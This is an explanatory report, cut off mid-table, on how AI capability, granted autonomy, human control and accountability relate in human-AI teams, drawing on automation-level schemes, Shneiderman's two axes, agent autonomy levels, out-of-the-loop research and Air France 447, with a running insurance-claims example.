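# When AI Capability and Human Control Conflict or Reinforce Each Other in Accountable Human-AI Teams

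## What capability, control and accountability mean in a human-AI team

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to coordinate to complete a task. A pilot and a flight computer can form one, and so can a radiologist and the software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers the word "supertools" to "team" because it keeps clear whose goals the machine serves. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US research review with military users in mind, kept "team" because people and AI systems depend on each other's work, but it rejected the idea that teammates must be equal in authority or responsibility. Writers in this field generally agree that a person should be in charge, partly because people are legally and morally accountable for what happens.

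The person in charge answers for results that the AI largely produces. Researchers disagree about whether a more capable AI gives that person more or less control over those results, partly because they use the words differently.

An insurance company might use an AI system to review each motor claim and recommend a payment. A claims officer reads the recommendation, approves or changes it, and the money goes out under her name. If she pays for a staged accident or refuses an honest customer, she has to explain her decision. The insurer then replaces the AI with a much better one and changes nothing else.

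### What the AI can do and what it may do

Capability is how well an AI system can perform a task, regardless of what people permit it to do. Granted autonomy is how much designers and organisations allow it to decide and do without a person's involvement. An insurer, for example, can measure an AI's capability by running it on last year's claims and counting its mistakes. That test would not show the AI's granted autonomy, which the insurer chooses and can change at any time without retraining the system.

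The National Academies committee describes autonomy in terms of whom a system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. One of its examples is space hardware that shuts itself down into a "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions on board. This hardware has high autonomy for one protective action but needs no great intelligence. An insurer's equivalent would be a simple rule that pays every windscreen claim under £200 with no human involved. It would be just as easy to build a system with high capability and little autonomy, such as an AI that judges claims better than any officer but may only write notes in the margin.

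In practice, capability and autonomy tend to rise together, since few insurers would let an unreliable system make payments. This makes them easy to confuse. An experiment that compares a weak adviser with a strong one tests the effect of capability, while one that compares advice with automatic payment tests the effect of autonomy.

Organisations can also give an AI partial autonomy by setting an operating envelope, which fixes limits on the inputs, outputs or circumstances in which the AI may act. The insurer might let the system pay claims on its own only when the photographs are clear and the payment is no more than £500.

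### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale of how much a machine does by itself has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. They were especially interested in supervisory control, where a person sets the goals, watches a partly autonomous machine and steps in when something goes wrong. The table paraphrases the short wording of the scale that later papers use and adds a version for the claims office.

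| Level | What the computer does | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer works from the bare file |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | It lists every payment the policy allows |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows three plausible amounts |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends £3,200 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It pays £3,200 once the officer clicks "approve" |
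| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It pays after 24 hours unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It pays and sends her a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It pays, and she can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It pays, and notifies her of cases that it selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It pays, and she has no part in it |

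The claims officer works at level 5. Moving to level 6 would reverse the effect of her doing nothing. If she is off sick for two days, a level 5 system pays nobody, whereas a level 6 system pays everybody. The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much advice the person receives, levels 5 and 6 in what the person's consent or silence does, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person finds out afterwards.

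A single number also hides which part of the job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a low or a high level:

- **Acquiring information.** The claims AI pulls together the policy, the photographs, the police report and the garage's quote.
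- **Analysing it.** The AI estimates the cost of the repair and the probability of fraud.
- **Selecting an action.** It recommends paying £3,200, or refusing.
- **Carrying the action out.** It transfers the money and writes to the customer.

The insurer can set each of these separately. In the running example, the software does nearly all of the acquiring and analysing, proposes a decision that the officer must confirm, and then executes it. Another insurer might let the AI collect documents and estimate costs but leave the decision entirely to staff. The early stages matter more than they seem to, because the officer bases her decision on a file the software put together. If the software never fetched a second, cheaper quote from another garage, she may study the recommendation carefully and still approve too much.

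Automation changes people's work as well as reducing it, which gave Parasuraman and his co-authors another reason for choosing carefully what to automate. The officer who used to assess damage now checks assessments, which is a different job and possibly a harder one to do well.

Stage and level together give the degree of automation, a rank order of how much of a task the machine performs. The degree rises as automation reaches later stages of the task and as the level within a stage increases. (Many authors, including the National Academies committee, use "level" and "degree" interchangeably.) Automatic payment ranks above a recommendation, which ranks above a cost estimate, but the ranking doesn't measure the size of those gaps.

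Some critics of these schemes object that levels of automation assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The human factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley reply that the division can change from moment to moment, and that the levels at least give a vague word like "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. Kaber still has doubts about prediction, and Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to him, agree that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex working systems. That seems a good reason to use the stages only to describe what the machine does, and to find out what the person does by observation.

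### Formal authority and effective control

The officer has formal authority, the recognised right to approve, change or stop what the AI does. She may still lack effective control, which is the ability to understand what the AI is doing, foresee what it will do and change the result in time. If the insurer gives her forty seconds per claim and a screen showing only one number, she has very little effective control, even though her formal authority is unchanged.

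*Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper by Grote, Parker and Crowston from work psychology and information science, divides control into influence, transparency and predictability. Influence means that the officer can change a payment and the change stands. Transparency means that she can see how the AI handles a claim, for instance which photographs it used and how it arrived at its estimate. Predictability means that she can anticipate its behaviour, such as its tendency to undervalue old cars with new engines. None of the three can replace the others. A "reject" button gives her influence, but if she can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, she will press it more or less at random. Even if she fully understands why a payment is wrong, that doesn't help much once the money has left.

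Sometimes people have authority over a system but no control over it. Grote and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which the pilots were in command of the aircraft but could not override its flawed software.

The National Academies committee reports a similar list from a NATO working group, which concluded that a person needs five things for meaningful control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, enough understanding of the situation, the ability to predict the system, and time to engage with it and change what it does. Freedom of choice comes close to formal authority, and most of the rest fits under influence, transparency and predictability. Time is the useful addition because it is the condition an organisation can remove without changing the software, by raising the number of claims per day.

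In management research, "control" can also mean constraining what other people do, as the insurer does with the officer through targets, rules and bonuses. Grote and her co-authors do not use this meaning when they discuss a person's control over an AI system, and neither does the rest of this report.

Three terms from human factors describe how a person with full authority can lack control or fail to use it. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. It overlaps with transparency and predictability, but those depend on what the system lets people see and expect, while situation awareness is a state of the person. Even a perfectly transparent AI doesn't give it to an officer who isn't looking. A person is out of the loop when she no longer follows a process closely enough to step in effectively. An officer who hasn't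 assessed a damaged car in three years may be out of the loop even when she tries hard. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or the absence of an alert, instead of examining the case oneself. An officer shows it when she could spot a forged invoice but doesn't open it because the AI didn't flag it.

### Accountability

In everyday speech, people often use "accountable" as praise. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which others can hold someone to account. The second sense is the relevant one for the claims officer, because she has to answer for her payments whether she is conscientious or careless.

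The standard definition of accountability as a mechanism comes from public administration. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and it need not be the party that gave the actor the job.

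Suppose the insurer's internal auditor picks out a £9,000 payment for a car worth £6,000. The officer must first explain what the AI recommended, what she looked at and when she approved the payment. The auditor can then question her, perhaps about why she never opened the valuation report. Finally, the auditor reaches a judgement, and she may receive a warning or lose her signing limit. She may also be rewarded, since Bovens counts rewards as consequences. Consequences need only be possible, but without that possibility the officer would only be passing on information. The forum does not have to impose them itself, so an auditor who can only report to a director still serves as a forum if the director can act.

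This definition excludes some things that often go by the name of accountability. A log that records every recommendation and every click makes the process more transparent, and an auditor would certainly want it, but Bovens does not count transparency alone, because it may be that nobody in particular examines the record. Asking claims staff for their views before buying the software is consultation, which comes before the conduct that anyone could judge. The giving of accounts comes afterwards. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the same order of events, even for cases where a forum monitors the actor as the work goes on. (People do of course behave differently when they expect questions later, and Bovens regards prevention as part of what accountability is for.)

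The definition does not require the actor to have had any control. The auditor can question the officer about an error the officer had no realistic chance of catching, and she will still face the consequences. She cannot pass the questions on to the software because, as Grote and colleagues point out, current legal standards require humans to answer for what AI systems do. Control without accountability also occurs, as when a developer decides how the system weighs evidence of fraud but never has to explain a refused claim. Control-accountability alignment means that the people who have the means to influence an outcome are the same people who must answer for it.

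### Three things that "control fell" can mean

Suppose a researcher reports that the officer's control fell after the insurer bought the better AI. This could mean that she lost the right to decide some claims, that she became worse at detecting and correcting errors, or that her judgement actually changed the final payment less often. The last sense is narrower than influence as a part of effective control, which refers to her means of changing a payment.

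An example with invented numbers illustrates how far capability, control and accountability can diverge. The officer handles 1,000 claims a month and, for simplicity, never overrules a correct recommendation. The old AI gets 100 claims wrong. The new one gets only 20 wrong, but she has come to rely on it and checks less. In a third arrangement, the insurer lets the new AI pay the 700 smallest claims by itself, so she has more than three times as long for each of the other 300. Ten of the AI's 20 errors are among those 300.

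| | Old AI | New AI | New AI, paying small claims itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims she has the right to decide | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Errors the AI makes | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 40 | 4 | 7 |
| Share of all errors she corrects | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| Wrong payments that go out | 60 | 16 | 13 |

When the new AI replaces the old one, she keeps the same right to decide, but the share of errors she corrects falls by half and her influence on results falls to a tenth of what it was. Customers are much better off. Under the third arrangement, she loses most of her authority but corrects more errors than before, and a larger share of them. She catches 7 out of 10 errors in the files she still sees.

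A fall in influence is especially easy to misread. If she had kept catching 40% of errors after the switch to the new AI, she would have corrected 8 payments instead of 40. Her influence would have dropped by four-fifths with no loss of skill or attention, only because the new AI made fewer errors.

Each meaning also requires a different kind of evidence. The insurer's rules and software settings show who has the right to decide. To learn whether the officer can detect errors, a researcher has to plant some, or wait for real ones, and measure how many she catches and how quickly. To measure her influence on results, the researcher has to compare the payments that went out with those the AI would have made alone, though this comparison doesn't establish whether her changes were improvements.

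Experimenters who measure several outcomes at once find that they diverge. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) varied how a person and a computer divided the work in a simulated control task. Automating the execution of actions helped performance most while the system worked normally, but it hurt people's recovery when the automation failed. Automating the choice between options raised situation awareness and lowered workload, but improved performance only slightly.

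## Whether automation and human control lie on one scale or two

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation form a single scale, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts without regard to the person. Read as a theory of control, the scale implies that the person loses every decision the machine gains. If the insurer lets its AI pay the 700 smallest claims, the claims officer decides 700 fewer claims, and a better screen would not return those decisions to her.

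The US Society of Automotive Engineers grades cars in the same way, from level 0, where the driver controls everything, to level 5, where the car handles every driving scenario on its own. Sheridan expected less of his scale than many of its users did. He later described it as a rudimentary idea, meant only as a way to think about machine behaviour and human roles (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024, *Human control of AI systems*).

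### Shneiderman's two axes

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that putting automation and human control on one scale, as he had done in earlier work, misleads designers into thinking they must choose between them. He gives each its own axis, which creates four quadrants.

Clocks, mousetraps and land mines have low automation and low human control. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control, because they have to act before anyone could intervene. Piano playing and baking combine low automation with high human control, because people do them for the satisfaction. Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for high levels of both, especially for complex tasks that nobody understands well. His examples include the phone camera, the thermostat and the lift. Software decides which lift car to send, but passengers press a button,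 see it light up and watch the floor numbers change, and firefighters can override the software.

Shneiderman warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the flight software of the Boeing 737 Max, which depended on a single sensor. The designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the pilots' manual. As a limit on human control, pilots can engage reverse thrust only after a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground, and few people would want to remove that restriction.

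He works through one product in all four quadrants, a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients.

| Human control | Automation | How the patient gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip delivers a fixed amount at regular times |
| Low | High | The machine sets doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High | Low | The patient squeezes a trigger; a lockout of typically 6 to 10 minutes and a limit on the total prevent an overdose |
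| High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, machine learning chooses the dose, and a hospital centre monitors hundreds of devices |

### When both concern the same decision

A phone camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the user points it, zooms, watches the preview and picks the moment. Shneiderman counts this as high automation with high control, but the automation concerns exposure and the control concerns framing. A defender of the single scale could give each function its own scale, with exposure near the automated end and framing at the human-controlled end. Parasuraman and his co-authors had already proposed something similar when they let designers set the level of automation separately for each stage of a task. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a review that applies Shneiderman's quadrants to teaching software,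 points out that one system can combine different levels of control and automation for different tasks and users, in which case a single point on the diagram describes an average.

How much control anti-lock brakes give the driver depends on which function one looks at. Shneiderman lists them with airbags as an example of high automation and low control. A few pages later, he includes them among designs that support both automation and control, because they help drivers keep traction on a bad road. Both descriptions seem right to me because they apply to different functions. The driver doesn't control the pulsing of the brakes but has more control over where the car goes.

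The machine's function here serves the person's. A resident with a thermostat no longer switches the boiler on and off, but she has better control of the temperature, which is what she wanted. So the objection that the two axes concern different functions doesn't refute Shneiderman's claim, but it does limit the claim to cases where people can express what they want as a setting and the machine reliably delivers it. A room temperature meets both conditions, but people can't express "pay the honest claims" as a setting.

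Automation and human control are harder to keep high together when the person and the machine could each make the same decision. A camera's autofocus sometimes settles on a nearby bush instead of the person behind it, and Shneiderman's answer is that the user can tap the face. For that picture, the tap shifts control from the camera to the user, as it would on a single scale. A user who taps on every shot is focusing by hand. But a user who taps only when the camera gets it wrong also controls the focus in the other pictures, because she can see the result, would recognise a mistake and has time to fix it. The camera can therefore do nearly all the focusing while she keeps effective control.

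The claims officer is worse off than the photographer in each of these respects. A preview shows the photographer whether the face is sharp, but nothing on the officer's screen shows whether somebody staged the accident. A payment is also harder to undo than a photograph.

The pain device is harder to place on two separate axes, because all four designs concern the same thing, the dose. In the third design, the patient decides when to take the drug and, within limits, how much. In the fourth, she asks for more and the machine works out the amount. Shneiderman rates human control as high in both, although she has less say over the dose in the fourth. She may well get safer pain relief, which would be a good reason to prefer that design, but it wouldn't give her more control. Some control also passes to the hospital's monitoring centre, and an axis labelled "human control" doesn't show which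 human has it. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do, so for now placing any product on his diagram is a matter of judgement.

Part of the trouble is that Shneiderman labels the scale he criticises "automation/autonomy", as if the terms were interchangeable, but places "computer autonomy" in the quadrant with low human control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks by fixed rules, and an autonomous system as one that performs tasks independently in particular contexts. This section draws the distinction slightly differently, between how much of the work a machine does and whether it may settle the result without the person. Shneiderman's claim that automation and human control are separate scales holds for the amount of work. An AI can collect the documents, estimate the damage and draft the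 decision, and the officer can still have every means of changing the payment. The claim fails for autonomy over a single decision, because granting that autonomy means letting the machine decide without her.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a more capable AI doesn't have to be given more autonomy. This matters if giving an AI autonomy competes with the person's control. Their paper is about AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Developers can keep an agent's model, tools and surroundings the same and still choose how often it stops to involve a person.

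In their example, the same agent gets the same request each time, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and only the user's role changes.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports when asked | Plans and runs the whole job |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share in parallel | Edits the plan and the results, and takes over any part |
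| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for direction | Comments, pauses the work and requests changes, perhaps without any means of taking over |
| Approver | Works alone until it hits an obstacle or a consequential step | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects |
| Observer | Produces the finished report by itself | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The claims officer is an approver. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", but they do not answer the question.

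The user's means of control shrink with each step down the right-hand column, so the five roles also form a single scale of control. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, whereas Shneiderman separates automation from control, and the two arguments fit together quite well. A better AI need not reduce the officer's authority if the insurer leaves her role unchanged, although her role does not indicate how well she performs it.

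*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework, similarly distinguishes what an agent can do from how much autonomy an organisation allows it. An assessment of the agent's capability informs that decision but doesn't determine it. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on tests of capability.

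The test that Feng and colleagues propose has some of the same weakness. An evaluator first runs the agent alone. If it meets a chosen accuracy threshold, it counts as an observer-level agent. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The least human involvement it needs determines its level. An agent can get a low grade because its designers made it stop and ask, or because it is too weak to finish alone, and the grade doesn't distinguish these cases. If a weak agent gets a better model and nothing else changes, its measured autonomy may rise without anyone having made a design decision.

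### Whether firms leave capability unused

An insurer can choose to keep requiring an officer's approval, but this may be expensive because it pays for the officer's time on every approval the AI requests. Once the AI can handle most claims alone, a manager will ask why the company still pays for these approvals, particularly if a competitor has stopped.

Products on the market offer some support for this worry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, uses the same five levels. It places agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5, with little opportunity to step in midway. Users of five of the 30 agents cannot easily steer the work between sending a request and receiving the result. Six business products let customers build agents that start when an email arrives or a database changes, and nobody is involved while the task runs. On some business platforms,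 customers cannot stop a single agent and have to stop all of them or withdraw the deployment. These facts don't show why the makers chose those settings, and most of the agents operate across a range of levels.

Data from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, suggest that an agent's autonomy does not depend on its capability alone. CFA UK's summary, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, reports that the longest uninterrupted work sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default. A fuller text of the study, The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026),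 raises the possibility that users changed this setting to suit themselves as they got used to the product.

Capability didn't determine autonomy in this case, which is what Feng and colleagues would expect. The developer's cautious default didn't fix the level of autonomy either, because users could relax it. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often and also interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced a routine check with a more selective one, although we can't tell from a count of interruptions whether they stopped the agent at the right moments.

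Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue an autonomy certificate setting the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The developer would have to renew it after changing the agent's tools or environment. This would keep a cautious insurer from later raising the level it had chosen, but only if certificates were compulsory.

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) object to a different separation in the same paper, where Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as independent of agency, meaning roughly what an agent's tools let it do. They argue that the two are linked in regulated work. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its powers must shrink to what it can handle reliably. They would let an agent scan new legislation continuously because it can only read and post summaries to an internal dashboard, but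 would have an agent that can alter official records wait for a person to trigger each step. This is advice about which combinations are workable, and they sketch the relationship without data. For the insurer, it suggests that the AI might prepare files overnight on its own while every payment still waits for the officer.

### Interdependence instead of levels

All of these schemes classify systems by how much the machine does without the person. The robotics researchers Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) think this is the wrong thing to design for. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, they call levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing human-machine teams because the levels neglect how the members depend on one another. If the officer and the AI both contact the garage about the same invoice, the problem is that neither knew what the other was doing,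 not that either had too much or too little autonomy.

The group's alternative, coactive design, starts from the points where one party needs something from the other, and requires three properties there. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing and knows. Predictability means each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the other does. These properties are close to the transparency, predictability and influence into which Grote and her co-authors divide control, but in coactive design they must apply in both directions.

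Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when autonomy rises and designers neglect these needs. In a computer game, 24 students at Delft University of Technology each worked with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The partners couldn't see each other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room. The experimenters programmed the agent to make no mistakes, so misplaced trust in a faulty partner couldn't explain the results.

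Every student played under four conditions. In the first, the student directed the agent step by step, telling it to go to a particular room, enter it, and pick up a particular block. The second combined some of these steps into single commands. In the third, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent chose where to search. In the fourth, the student told the agent to achieve the goal, and the agent did everything else, including choosing which block to get. The agent communicated only to report that it had completed a task.

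The researchers expected that as the agent's autonomy rose, it would take less work to manage but become harder to follow. The students' rankings supported both predictions, with test statistics of 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for awareness of the agent's actions, where anything above 7.8 counted as significant. The agent also spent less time idle at higher autonomy, but this did not make the team reliably faster.

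Average completion times improved up to a point and then got worse, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next, while a typical coordination error added about 30 seconds. The paper also reports that 83 percent of the students were not fastest in the fourth condition, which is only slightly above the 75 percent expected if the four conditions made no difference.

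In the fourth condition, and almost only there, partners wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour. The agent also blocked the student's way into a room far more often in that condition. Teams lost ten blocks in all, five of them in the fourth condition and three in the first. When asked which team had performed best, 63 percent of the students chose the third condition and 17 percent chose the fourth. One student explained the preference for the third as "automatic, but still have control".

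The experiment gives good evidence that more autonomy can make a partner harder to follow even when it makes no mistakes, but only weak evidence that this slows the team down. The experiment also changed two things at once, because only the fourth condition let the agent choose the block. No condition let the partners share their plans, so the study can't show that better communication would have solved the problem, though a single message such as "I'm fetching the red one" might have removed much of the duplicated work.

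### Supervising an AI or teaming with it

Tsamados and colleagues extend the argument to systems built on foundation models, large models that developers train on vast datasets and adapt to many tasks. They compare two approaches to control. In supervisory control, a person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. In teaming, people and AI systems adjust their roles as they work and produce the result together.

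Tsamados and colleagues think supervision is a poor fit for foundation models. The models process more material than a person can follow, and their outputs vary so much that a supervisor may not know what abnormal behaviour would look like. It is also difficult to specify in advance when the supervisor should step in. Supervision provides only "negative control", the power to correct the system after something goes wrong. Tsamados and colleagues want "positive control", in which people contribute to the system's behaviour throughout. An officer with positive control would tell the AI early on that a garage has a history of inflated invoices, instead of first seeing the inflated amount in its final recommendation.

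They set four requirements for this kind of teaming. The partners need a shared understanding of the task, their roles and their limits. They need channels through which each can report changes, malfunctions and doubts. They must be able to commit to a course of action, so that any departure from it is noticeable. They also need conventions, which teams develop by working together repeatedly.

Three of these requirements depend on much of the predictability that foundation models supposedly lack. If the officer can't recognise the AI's normal behaviour when she supervises it, calling it her teammate won't help her do so. Tsamados and colleagues concede part of this when they describe the shared picture as probably the hardest requirement to meet with such models. They also concede that research on teaming has focused more on performance than on human control, and that most of its experiments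 use simulated tasks in laboratories. Their case for teaming is a hypothesis about control with little direct evidence.

One of their premises is also out of date. In 2024 they could describe foundation models as dependent on regular prompting and on people checking each output, which gave users frequent chances to steer. The business agents in the 2025 index that start work when an email arrives give users far fewer chances. Positive control over such an agent has to come from features that somebody deliberately builds in.

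Some researchers reject the word "teammate" for AI. Shneiderman prefers "supertools". He expects that designers who stop comparing computers with people will make better use of features that people lack, such as advanced sensors and information-rich displays, and will be clearer about human responsibility. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) reports that the dispute continues and considers the critics' fear of losing oversight valid. He argues that AI can be both a tool and a collaborator at once, provided that people keep the leadership and the final authority.

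The two camps disagree more about words than about practice. Shneiderman wants systems to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, which is close to what Johnson and Bradshaw's group asks for. They disagree about whether a system may redistribute work during a task. Flexible roles help a team handle situations that nobody planned for, but they make it harder to establish afterwards who was responsible for a decision when it went wrong. If the AI took over part of a file on Tuesday and handed it back on Thursday, an auditor questioning the officer about a bad payment would first have to find out whether she was responsible for stopping it.

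## How delegation weakens the ability to take over

Suppose the insurer's AI fails with 50 claims half processed, and the claims officer has to finish them by hand. She doesn't know how far each claim has got, because the AI was handling them. She also hasn't estimated repair costs from photographs for two years. She could solve the first problem by spending a morning reading the files, but the second would take weeks of practice. Human factors researchers describe both as being out of the loop, although the causes differ and there is much more evidence for the first.

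Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how delegation weakens the ability to take over. It covers industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave her the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include taking over when something goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that only a person who has been controlling the process all along can do this well.

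### Losing track within minutes

According to Bainbridge, an operator who runs a plant by hand keeps in mind the current readings, her predictions about what the plant will do, and her decisions about what she will do next. This picture takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has been watching an automatic plant and suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time, so she acts on very little information.

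How much an operator's loss of awareness matters depends on the speed of the process. If the operator has several minutes to respond, they can work out what is happening. If a failure unfolds within seconds, even an operator who was in full control would react too late. Bainbridge thought such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The loss of awareness does the most harm between these extremes, where the operator has time to respond only if they already know what is happening.

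Telling the operator to pay attention is not enough. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

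In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how handing over decisions affects people who later have to decide alone. People did a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, software that uses stored rules to recommend a decision. Some had no help, some received advice, and others mostly watched the system decide. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it. People who had delegated more took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. They knew the basic facts about as well as the people who had worked without help, but understood less of what those facts meant. Partial automation did less harm than full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working through decisions to passively following them.

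A slower decision would hardly matter to the claims officer. It matters a good deal more to a pilot.

### Losing the skill over months

Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how strongly and how soon to act. Bainbridge describes an experienced operator moving a plant to a new setting with a few well-chosen actions, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. A former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may be a beginner again. If the readings swing after she takes over, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or her control is clumsy. She also takes over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs better control than usual.

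Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people retrieve most easily what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because people learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. She also noticed that the first generation of automated plants depended on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later operators would have no chance to acquire those skills. An organisation may therefore not notice the problem until its experienced staff retire.

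Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene, whereas operators at a plant with frequent alarms get practice on the job.

The officer loses practice because the insurer delegated the task, a decision about granted autonomy. A more capable AI that only checked her estimates after she made them would not reduce her practice. But once the insurer has delegated the task, a more capable AI hands it back less often, so she gets even less practice.

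That can still be worthwhile. Suppose the old AI breaks down on ten days a year, with 50 claims each day, and an officer in good practice gets 5 of the 50 wrong. The new AI breaks down on one day a year, and the officer, now badly out of practice, gets 20 wrong. Errors during breakdowns fall from 50 a year to 20, even though each breakdown now leads to four times as many. An insurer would accept this, but an airline can't accept it so easily, because one badly handled failure may kill everyone on board.

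### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals that blocked its speed sensors. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain rested. The flight-control software also dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

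Usable speed readings had returned within about a minute. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 report that the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded many times. It also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

The accident fits both halves of Bainbridge's account. The pilots had to understand within seconds a situation that the autopilot had been managing, and use a skill that airline pilots seldom practise at cruising altitude. But the cockpit was also confusing. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action set off the alarm. The accident therefore can't show how much of the failure came from delegation and how much from the cockpit.

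In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley called the general problem the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to and be able to take over. This combines claims about how much people delegate and how capable the machine is. Most of the experiments in the dispute that follows vary only how much people delegate.

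### Eighteen experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare the expected pattern to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails. One of their examples is software that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. The more of this work the software does, the better the surgeon should perform while it works, and the worse when it fails.

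The group had tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis, with Linda Onnasch as first author, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Too few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rank orders and a statistic called Kendall's tau.

Tau measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose the insurer tests how well officers cope when each of three increasingly automated systems breaks down: one that estimated costs, one that recommended payments and one that paid automatically. This gives three pairs of systems to compare. A pair agrees if officers coped better after losing the more automated system, and disagrees if they coped worse. Without ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It is −1 if officers coped worse with every increase in automation. If they coped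 worse in two of the pairs and better in the third, it is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −.33.

The researchers calculated a tau for each experiment and averaged the results.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | Reported p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
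| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

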